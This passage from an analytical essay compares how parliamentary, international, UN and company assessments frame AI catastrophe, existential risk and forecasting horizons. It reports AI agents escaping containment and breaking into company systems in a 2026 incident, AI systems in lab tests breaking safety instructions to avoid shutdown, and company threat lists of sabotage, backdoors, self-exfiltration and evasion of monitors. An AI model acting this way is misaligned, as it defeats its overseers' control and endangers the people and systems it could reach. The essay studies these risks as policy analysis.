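- A model could help someone release a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited research in which models had identified pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explained how to engineer them and suggested suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
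- More advanced models could become destructive cyber tools, perhaps as agents that improve and copy themselves.
- A model built into a power grid or water system could fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to repair something whose workings they could not trace.

The committee wrote in its discussion that most of its evidence suggested such events were "less likely" within three years, but in its conclusion it changed this to "not likely". "Less likely" is a comparison, presumably with the immediate harms, and could describe a 20% chance, while "not likely" is a forecast. In both places the committee added that nobody could rule such events out, particularly as new models appeared.

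The committee's window ran to early 2027, but some of its evidence stopped at 2025. For catastrophic risks it drew partly on the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, in which officials had set that limit because AI was changing too fast to assess further.

Dame Angela McLean, by then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that people knew which warning signs to look for before a pandemic but had not worked these out for the more catastrophic AI risks. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to publish possible routes to catastrophe and the warning signs of each "as an immediate priority". It also recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it naive to rely on companies' promises.

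The committee made these strong recommendations for an event it considered unlikely. It evidently believed that 1,000 deaths were worth preparing for even at a low probability, and that the lack of warning signs made preparation more urgent.

### From three years to "exaggerated"

The committee discussed existential risk separately because the register's scale did not cover it. It described a scenario in which governments and companies build extremely capable AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage, and people then lose control. For comparison, it cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war and more than 7 billion in a biological extinction event.

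The inquiry's witnesses disagreed. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Stuart Russell agreed that such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but called them "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they still lacked important features, such as the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to add them. The committee also noted surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and others whose respondents thought it unlikely.

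The House of Lords inquiry concluded that there was a "remote chance" of an existential catastrophe, but that one was almost certain not to occur within three years and highly likely not to occur within ten. The summary of its report called wider concerns about the risk "exaggerated".

The evidence supports the ten-year forecast quite well. Suppose the 10% figure is right and only human-level AI could cause such a catastrophe. Even if human-level AI led to catastrophe half the time, the chance of catastrophe by 2035 would be 5%. If it did so one time in ten, the chance would be 1%.

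The same evidence gives almost no support for "exaggerated". A 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2035 leaves a 90% chance that it arrives later or never, and the committee had no estimate of how that 90% divides between the two. If, for illustration, the chance of arrival at any time is 60% and catastrophe follows one time in ten, the total risk is 6%, of which only one percentage point falls before 2035. The committee's forecast would then be correct but would cover a sixth of the risk. Russell's testimony does not support "exaggerated" either, since he declined to offer reassurance about the second decade.

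The committee also did not make clear whose concerns it meant, or what probability of catastrophe it considered too high. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% are both concerned, but only the second may be exaggerating.

The committee may have meant "exaggerated" as a comment on priorities. It complained elsewhere that the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety and was neglecting both commercial opportunities and nearer-term risks. This claim is more defensible, because a danger can be real and still receive too much of the government's attention. But the evidence for it would have to come from budgets, staffing and legislative time, not from forecasts of when AI will reach human level.

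### What "highly likely" means

British intelligence analysts use a scale that attaches percentages to certain phrases, so that readers do not have to guess how likely an event is meant to be. The scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment and appears in the 2023 register. The Lords committee used three of the scale's phrases when writing about existential risk.

| The committee's wording | Percentage on the official scale | Implied chance of the catastrophe |
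|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not to occur within three years | 95–100% | 0–5% within three years |
| "Highly likely" not to occur within ten years | 80–90% | 10–20% within ten years |
| A "remote chance" that it will occur | 0–5% | 0–5%, with no date given |

On this reading the committee contradicted itself, because an event cannot have a 10% chance of happening within a decade and at most a 5% chance of happening at all.

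The ten-year figure would also be alarming. If the danger were spread evenly over the decade, a 10–20% chance would amount to roughly 5–11% over five years. Since the harm would exceed 1,000 deaths, the register would score the risk 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same as a pandemic, and a committee that believed this would not have worried about exaggeration.

The committee's members were probably using "highly likely" in its ordinary sense. The committee never wrote that it was following the official likelihood scale, and it called its use of the register approximate. In that ordinary sense, an event with a 99.9% chance is "highly likely", so there is no contradiction.

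But then the forecast is very uninformative. "Highly likely not" could leave a risk of 15% or of 0.1%, a 150-fold difference. Readers in Whitehall, who use the scale every day, might well have assumed 10–20%. The committee borrowed a table precise enough to separate 40 deaths from 41, but gave no numerical range for the probability of existential risk. Even a very wide range would have been more informative than any of the three phrases.

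### The objection and the defence

When the House of Lords debated the report in November 2024, Lord Strasburger objected to its treatment of existential risk. In the committee's defence, it had announced its three-year window at the start. It chose language models as a manageable case study, and Blunsom and Russell both doubted that such models alone would lead to superintelligence. It also acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether and when an existential catastrophe might occur, and that the government had a duty to monitor "all eventualities".

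The committee's practical advice would also help against the larger danger of extinction. Compulsory tests could reveal systems that evade control as well as systems that assist terrorists. Research into warning signs could help with both, since one of the committee's routes to catastrophe involved software that improves and copies itself. Whether such software kills 10,000 people or everyone may depend on how far it gets before someone stops it. As with the White House's argument in 2016, a government could adopt most of these measures without deciding whether extinction was likely.

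That defence justifies the committee's recommendations better than its use of the word "exaggerated". The committee treated missing warning signs as an urgent problem for catastrophes, but did not ask whether they should also make it less confident about existential risk. By calling the concerns exaggerated, it gave ministers a reason to skip measures that only the larger danger would justify, some of which might take longer than three years to put in place. The committee hoped that concerns would decline as understanding grew and developers became more responsible, but it said less about what should happen if the concerns turned out to be right.

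### The claim that existential risk is a distraction

The committee wrote that existential risk must not "distract" policymakers from more immediate priorities. Several witnesses, including Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had told it that this was already happening. Another company, Kairoi, worried that the debate drew attention away from AI's benefits.

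People who make this argument begin with harms that are already happening. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to an open letter that called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual ones: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. In their view, talk of all-powerful future machines also drew attention away from the people who build and sell AI, who are the ones regulators can hold responsible.

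A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, added that governments may race one another to control AI if they come to see it as an all-powerful machine. It also argued that if the main question is whether superintelligence will kill everyone, the discussion will tend to be among technologists and company executives, while people harmed by present systems have little say.

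One can accept the strongest version of this argument and still believe that extinction is possible. Parliamentary time, research money and public attention are limited, and a government that can pass one AI law this year has to choose what to put in it. Someone wrongly denied a job or a benefit by a faulty algorithm has a claim on those resources now, while the victim of a future catastrophe may never exist.

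The "distraction" argument attracts people with opposing aims. Gebru and her colleagues want stricter rules for AI companies, whereas Andreessen Horowitz invests in such companies. The committee noted that some organisations may have an interest in playing risks up or down. The argument may still be right, but it can lead either to more regulation of present harms or to less regulation altogether.

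The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that a grave risk deserves attention even if its probability is low. British officials already apply this principle. They included a shipping accident on the register with a likelihood of less than 0.2%, and the committee wanted urgent work on AI catastrophes that it thought unlikely. By that standard, a "remote chance" of billions of deaths justifies further investigation.

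Price's principle determines whether a government should pay attention to a risk, but not how much. A low threshold would also include asteroid strikes, engineered plagues and many other dangers, each with supporters asking for money. Someone who accepts the distraction argument could agree that existential risk deserves a small team and still think it has been getting a large one.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, partly tested whether concern about one danger crowds out concern about another. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate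 effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about various AI risks.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks without making them less worried about immediate ones, such as discrimination or misinformation. If the distraction argument applied to individual opinion, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

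This is good evidence against the idea that people can only worry about a fixed amount at once. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited time and an hour spent on one risk is not available for another. The participants also read only a few headlines, which is different from living through years of coverage. To test the committee's version of the claim, researchers would need to track what happens to money, staff and legislation for present harms when a government takes up existential risk.

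The committee's own evidence contains a small example of how concern about extreme risks helped to fund an organisation that could also work on discrimination. Ministers had set up the AI Safety Institute mainly to study the most advanced systems and their gravest dangers. Sam Cannicott, an official in the science and technology department, told the committee that the institute would also examine societal harms and bring in professional ethicists, though it isn't clear from that promise how much of the budget this work would get.

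## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel, 2024–2026

Governments commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, three months before the Lords committee published its report on the next three years. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a standing panel to do similar work for all its member states. Neither group had to limit its analysis to risks before a particular date. Both covered loss of control over AI in the same documents as jobs, discrimination and energy use, but did not settle how likely it was.

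### A report about a type of system

The assessment commissioned after the Bletchley summit became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the nations at the summit mandated the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had full discretion over the content.

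The first edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, according to Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published*. That scope excludes a program that only scores loan applications, however much harm it does today, and includes a far more capable successor to ChatGPT, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2040. Readers therefore have less reason to take an omission as a judgement that a risk is far-fetched than they did with the Lords committee's inquiry, which was limited by both system and date.

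The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described large-scale cyber risks as difficult to rule out in the "near term". The second described possible paths to 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Progress could level off near current capabilities, slow down, continue steadily or "accelerate dramatically". These paths differ so much that a horizon of about five years is little help in judging risks that depend on new capabilities. AI systems might be able to escape human control well before 2030 if progress accelerated, but might still be unable to do so by then if it levelled off in 2026.

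The interim version had already shown that experts disagreed about loss of control, and the January 2025 edition set out three positions. As Computer Weekly quotes it, "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. By stating all three positions and giving a reason for the third, the report is fairer than the footnote in the EU's ethics guidelines, which said that "many others" found such concerns unrealistic.

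But the sentence has no date, so the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who expected most of the danger after 2100, could honestly place themselves in the first camp or the third, depending on the period they considered.

The 2026 edition was more definite about the present. It concluded that AI systems could not yet create a loss-of-control scenario, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might become able to, according to Computer Weekly. A disaster in 2031 would contradict neither statement, because the first concerns February 2026 and the second admits that the date is unknown. The 2026 edition also listed the "timeframe of emerging risks" among the things nobody yet knows how to measure well.

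### The evidence dilemma

The series also introduced the phrase "evidence dilemma", which now appears in many official documents. A government that waits for clear evidence of a danger may act too late, but if it acts early, it has to rely on thin evidence and may choose a measure that is wrong or unnecessary. The White House argued in 2016 that some policies are worthwhile whether or not the fears are justified, so the dilemma concerns only the remaining policies.

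Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100 units if it is. A safeguard costs 2 units. It has a 50% chance of working if it is designed now, with little evidence, and a 90% chance if it is designed later, with good evidence.

- Acting now has an expected net benefit of 10% × 50% × 100 − 2, or 3 units.
- Waiting pays off only if the danger is real and the evidence arrives in time. If the chance of timely evidence is *w*, the expected net benefit is 10% × *w* × (90% × 100 − 2), or 8.8*w* units.

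Waiting is better if *w* is above about 34%. If the early safeguard were as good as the late one, acting now would be worth 7 units, and waiting would be better only if *w* were above about 80%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the quality of early measures, and people who agree completely about the danger can still disagree about when to act.

A government can also try to raise *w*, the chance of timely evidence. At 30%, its best choice in the example is to act now, which is worth 3 units. If better testing raised the chance to 60%, waiting would be worth about 5.3 units. This is the case for spending money on evidence before safeguards. The example leaves out a common option, acting early and correcting the measure later. If the measure is easy to correct, the dilemma is much milder.

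The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took up the idea from the 2026 edition in its preliminary report, which gives several reasons why the evidence might not arrive in time. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. AI models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. If that ability improves as models become more capable, the evidence could become less reliable just when officials need it most, and a longer forecasting horizon would not solve that problem.

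The panel still called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to tests that change over time, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release.

### A standing panel at the UN

The General Assembly established the panel by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel must report every year and can also issue shorter "thematic briefs". It may describe evidence and disagreements but may not prescribe policy.

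The resolution sets no forecasting window, and its main restriction is that the panel's work must stay within the "non-military domain". The panel quotes this restriction, so readers have no reason to take its omission of autonomous weapons as reassurance. But the restriction still affects what the panel can say about catastrophe. The Lords committee's scenario for an existential disaster included military competition, so the UN panel could examine only the other parts of that scenario.

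Earlier, in 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, the temporary group that wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*, surveyed experts about AI harms over roughly the next 18 months. Researchers can soon check forecasts over a horizon this short, and it suits harms that are already spreading, such as deepfakes, but it is a poor way to find out about risks that depend on a new capability. The advisory body published its final report in September 2024. Eighteen months from then was March 2026, two months before the start of the incident that later put loss of control at the top of the new panel's agenda.

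Any fixed window can narrowly miss an event, so the timing is partly bad luck. But the standing panel can update its findings often, without having to forecast events. Its next annual report will inform a UN dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, and it can publish a brief whenever something happens. Frequent updates help with risks that change quickly, but not with those that take a long time to prepare for.

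### Catastrophe without dates

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In the executive summary, it warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It did not define "catastrophic" or discuss human extinction. Its examples of malicious use range from fraud to biotechnology, so "catastrophic" covers harms of very different sizes.

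The panel was more specific about loss of control. It wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. It reported laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described a feedback loop in which developers use AI to build better AI. Some forecasters expect this loop to speed up progress, and the panel thought it would make loss of control more likely because systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

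It handled time by dividing the future into three periods without giving years for any of them.

| Period | What the panel expects from AI | What it expects from safety and governance |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, widespread reasoning models, early agents doing real tasks | Nothing listed |
| Medium term | Models that can reason about causes, networks of agents, AI combined with robotics | Mature tools for understanding models; established governance frameworks |
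| Long term | Self-improving agents, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor | Nothing listed |

The table avoids false precision by leaving out years, but its order of events is still an optimistic forecast. It puts mature tools and established rules in the medium term, before the self-improving agents for which they would be most needed. Elsewhere the panel warned that governance was falling behind and reported that AI developers were using AI to write 75% of their new code. That is already a step towards self-improvement, although humans still direct the work. The table doesn't show how likely the panel thought it was that self-improving agents would arrive before the safeguards were ready.

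The panel published numbers for other uncertain outcomes but gave no comparable range for loss of control. For AI's contribution to American productivity growth, it cited a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters with a median of about 1.2% a year by 2030, and it noted that economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Treating the two subjects differently is defensible, because economists have long records of productivity to work from and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Still, readers would have learned more from a survey on loss of control, even one with a wide spread, than from the word "may".

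The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. As a claim about probability, this is very weak, because science can't guarantee that about many things. It matters more as a claim about the burden of proof, because Bengio was asking for a reason to feel safe, whereas the AAAI panel of 2009 and the Stanford panel of 2016 had wanted a reason to worry. Which of the two a government should demand depends on how bad the worst outcome is and how much it would lose by holding back a useful technology, and Bengio's statement doesn't establish either.

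### The incident and the September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the restrictions meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. On 21 September the UN panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

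The panel distinguished between statements about what had happened, the mechanisms involved, and severe loss of control in the future. For what had happened, it relied on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by the testing organisation METR. The mechanisms included how training can lead an AI system to pursue goals its developers did not intend and how greater capability can help it find loopholes. The panel did not estimate a probability or a date for severe loss of control.

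In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel said that it did not predict severe loss of control, but that it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Most earlier official reports had not made the second point. The Lords committee and the 2016 Stanford panel had both used forecasts for a limited period to give reassurance with no time limit.

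Sorting statements by their evidence can partly replace a forecasting window, without the window's worst side effect, excluding risks whose timing is unknown. With a three-year window, the panel would have had to decide whether severe loss of control could occur within three years, which it could not estimate. Under its own scheme, the risk stays in the document, labeled by how much is known about it. Critics can also object to specific claims. For example, they might accept the whole account of the summer but reject the claim that the same mechanisms would produce worse results in more capable agents.

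Bengio said in the press release that researchers had long warned about a combination of three conditions: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. If all three are necessary for loss of control, removing any one would prevent it. The panel called poor cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident, and better security would remove the third condition. On that basis alone, a reader could conclude that the problem was an ordinary one.

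The panel doubted that the conditions were independent. A more capable agent might understand a safeguard and plan around it, creating the environment that allows it to act. If so, security that would have been sufficient in 2026 could fail against a later system, though fixing the environment will keep working if capable agents remain easy to confine. The incident shows that agents could defeat one company's precautions during one summer, but not how well much better precautions would hold against much better agents.

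The scheme makes planning difficult, because a minister choosing between a safeguard that takes six months and one that takes eight years needs at least rough dates, and the panel gave none. A statement that nobody knows the probability can also never turn out to be wrong. The three conditions partly help, because officials could track each of them and start the slow projects when two are clearly in place. But officials would have to agree in advance on what "in place" means, as the White House's 2016 milestones also required.

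Newspapers reported the launch in opposite ways. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is 'unravelling'* (2026) said that an AI system breaking out and attacking another company "isn't a hypothetical anymore". The next day, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) carried an Agence France-Presse story with a headline about the panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. The panel did write that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and some of its members did criticise talk of doom.

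*AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts reject AI doomsday talk"; 陈, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, reports what the UN experts said. Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, thought stirring up fear did little to help. Ressa complained that people had treated AI risk as either certain ruin or irrelevant. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only reasonably infer and still disagree about.

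They were responding to people who had predicted when AI would cause extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, had said AI developers believed it would happen before 2030. On 18 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said there was a 0% chance that the world would end in 2030. Huang's forecast covers a clear period, but no evidence could justify a probability of exactly zero. The panel's evidence does not support Coxon's date either.

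### Does official attention make speculation respectable?

One worry about these reports is that they give guesses the authority of governments. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out, technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in a UN statement that the realities it described were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". UN News (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." Both statements go further than the panel did. The panel had mostly reviewed existing research, it described its findings as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, and one of its main points was how much remains unknown.

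Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, is a more careful critic. In Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he regrets a "drastic shift" in the AI debate from evidence-based safety to "arguments based on speculation and existential risks". But he praised the report itself as an evidence-based overview, and valued it for showing where experts with "wildly different opinions" disagree. His comments support both the complaint about speculation and the view that a well-made official report can remedy it.

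Kapoor's own test is marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do. When a class at MIT showed in 2023 that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, he pointed out that the same information was on Wikipedia. The test works well for misuse, where AI can be compared with an existing technology, but it is harder to apply to loss of control, because no earlier technology could deliberately evade its operators.

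His contrast between evidence and speculation can also serve as boundary-work, because the meaning of "evidence-based" determines which risks qualify. If it means that a harm must already have happened, a risk that depends on a new capability can never qualify in advance, and the rule works like a forecasting window of zero years. If laboratory tests and arguments about mechanisms also count, loss of control qualifies, as it did for the UN panel, which put "evidence-based assessment" in the title of its preliminary report. Neither standard is obviously right, since the strict one misses new dangers and the loose one could admit many unlikely ones. An assessment should therefore say which it uses.

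Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's attempt at neutrality was itself political. He objects to its definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but omits the people who design and train them. A government that uses this definition may overlook those people when it assigns blame.

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson (2026) extend this complaint to the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. (Dignum is the ethicist who, according to Klöver and Fanta, threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its long-term section.) The three argue that OpenAI's agents behaved predictably. If developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and leave the rules weak, harmful shortcuts become the logical route. They blame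 the company for the failure and argue that calling it "loss of control" makes careless engineering look like a mysterious natural event.

Tucker and colleagues also quote the panel's passage on the worst outcomes, in which some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others think them "highly unlikely", and no reliable estimate exists. They regard this as only a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern. They would rather not base any policy on a contested story about catastrophe, because in their view legal liability for corporate misconduct is already a sufficient reason to act.

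This point holds up well for the incident itself but less well for what might follow it. Courts can hold a company responsible for a break-in without deciding whether AI might one day escape everybody's control, so liability is one of the policies that make sense on either view. But the panel had noted that some losses are too large for a single firm to cover. A company with $200 billion in assets that causes $2 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Liability therefore deters companies least from causing the largest harms. Whether more is needed depends on how likely those harms are, and Tucker and colleagues can leave that question out only if they are confident of the answer.

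Both explanations of the incident can be true, because a company can be negligent in deploying a system whose behaviour it cannot reliably predict. The panel's account does not require anyone to excuse OpenAI, although a sentence that attributes a failure to "agent activity" without mentioning a company makes it easier to do so.

### The United States steps back

The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. A year earlier, a few weeks after the first edition came out, Vice President J. D. Vance said at the AI summit in Paris that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", as Ali reports. The speech shows the direction of American policy, but it came too long before the second edition to be treated as the reason for the later decision.

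Kapoor read part of Vance's speech as a reaction to the idea that safety required shutting AI down. If he was right, the wider debate about extinction may have reduced political support for the assessment, even though the assessment was more cautious. Kapoor also saw a danger in the reaction, since companies might take greater risks if governments openly disavowed safety.

The experts controlled the text whether or not a government signed it, so an assessment that the American government does not support may be just as accurate. But it has less influence over the companies it is mainly about. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel.

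### Mandates, members and evidence

The treatment of loss of control in official reports changed considerably between the EU's 2019 footnote and the UN's 2026 brief, and the order of events gives some idea why.

Bengio has led both bodies, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, so the two are not independent confirmations of each other. But he could not set the UN panel's agenda alone. In a message that The Millennium Project (2026) published in May, he wrote that the panel's members were "much more worried about current harms", inequality and human rights. He reported "pushback against what is more hypothetical", and expected the panel to mention AI deception but not the loss of control that might result from it. An earlier brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, hosted by the United Nations University (UNU), states that deception can result in loss of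 control.

About six weeks later, the panel's report named loss of control after all. The incident cannot have been the public reason, because OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only on 21 July, three weeks after the report came out, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The panel already had laboratory evidence of AI systems deceiving testers and resisting shutdown, and a mandate broad enough to cover loss of control. The members who had objected may have found that evidence persuasive or accepted a few paragraphs as a compromise, but the message and the report don't show which.

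The incident's effect is clearer in September, when the panel made loss of control the subject of its first brief. In July the panel had given examples of the briefs it planned, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Loss of control was not among them, though the panel left room for pressing issues as they arose. Its mandate allowed it to respond quickly, and it chose this subject because of the new evidence.

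80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, concluded that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality". This is fair for some of the arguments. In 2026, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company without a human directing them, which a sceptic could previously have called science fiction. But 80,000 Hours also thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe "within the next 1–10 years". The incident is much weaker evidence for that, because it caused no catastrophe, people stopped it, and a single case is little evidence of how fast later developments will come.

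## Company risk reports and safety laws, 2025–2026

AI companies also publish risk assessments, many of which cover a single model instead of a number of years. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the model as "low". Two months earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Both judgements can be right, because Hubinger was mainly worried about future models, which Anthropic's rating did not cover.

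### What the "low" rating covers

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each new model. It also issues a broader risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). To justify its rating in the system card, the company starts from the latest risk report and describes what the new model changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents in a newsletter, calls this a "delta" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He tentatively agreed with the November rating.

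Most of the argument for that rating is therefore in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and takes account of events up to 15 July. The evidence on Mythos 5.2 itself is newer. METR (2026) tested an early version and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before the release.

The rating covers catastrophic harm that a model causes through misaligned behaviour, which excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic listed eight ways a model could cause such harm, including by sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in software, copying itself out of the company's control and undermining decisions in a major government. The company considered both its own and its customers' use of the models, and thought customers' use less likely to lead to catastrophe.

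The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving signs that monitors could catch. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic also warned that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Any of these could invalidate the rating, even without a new model release.

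The rating excludes risks from future models, except that Anthropic counted ways today's models could corrupt later ones, such as by poisoning their training data. This limit is clear, so readers have no reason to take "low" as a forecast for 2030.

Some of the company's earlier assessments also covered models it had not yet built. In February 2026, its argument about automated AI research applied to Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", according to a review by METR (2026). A 2025 pilot report also claimed to cover future models within a specified scope, according to METR (2025). A capability limit of this kind is a forecasting horizon whose length in months depends on how fast the company improves its models. Mowshowitz reports that METR recently estimated AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If capabilities improved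 faster by the same factors, the same limit would cover a much shorter period, because a year's worth of progress would take a little over six months at the lower factor and four months at the higher one.

### OpenAI's thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

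One sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI can therefore prepare for a capability that no model has yet without forecasting when it will arrive. The White House's 2016 milestones were based on the same idea, but OpenAI also states in advance what it will do when it reaches a milestone.

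Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure it, among other conditions. It put some other capabilities, including long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards, in a separate research category. Requiring a test makes the commitments easier to enforce, but a danger can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it.

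A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic revised its definitions for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. A company may have good reasons for a change, but making it just as a model approaches the threshold loses much of the benefit of having set the threshold early.

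### Hubinger's two judgements

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hubinger publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, personally estimating the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Gaydio, a British radio station, also reported his view that "the risk from present models is low". He feared that AI systems would design ever more capable successors until one far surpassed people, and he thought progress towards that point was quicker than expected.

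Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the company's models from summer 2025.

The two judgements can be consistent. Suppose the chance that AI causes extinction is 0.1% in the first year and grows by half every year after that. By the tenth year it is 3.8%, and the cumulative probability over the decade is about 11%, more than half of it from the last two years. Two assessors who agreed about every year would still report very different risks if one assessed only the first year and the other assessed the whole decade. The judgements also cover different models, since Anthropic rated only its own and Hubinger's estimate includes those built by any company or government.

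The evidence for the two judgements is very unequal. Anthropic spent more than 60 pages of the August report on misalignment in its present models. Hubinger gave his estimate about superintelligence in a post on X, and nobody can test a system that does not exist. His estimate is less certain, but it would have larger consequences if true.

A reader who sees only "low" may conclude that the company examined the risk of extinction and found it small, much as the Lords committee went from a forecast about the next few years to the word "exaggerated". If the only figure reported is "more than 10%", readers may think that the chatbots they use now have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and wonder why they are still on sale. Recalling today's models would be a sensible response to that belief but would do little about the danger Hubinger described, since other developers could still build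 the later systems. Darren Jones, a former British minister, responded to Hubinger's comments by calling for a new multinational treaty on AI, which is much better suited to a danger from future systems.

### "Foreseeable" in European and Californian law

Legislators have mostly used adjectives such as "foreseeable", rather than a number of years, to define which future harms a company must consider. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced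 models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

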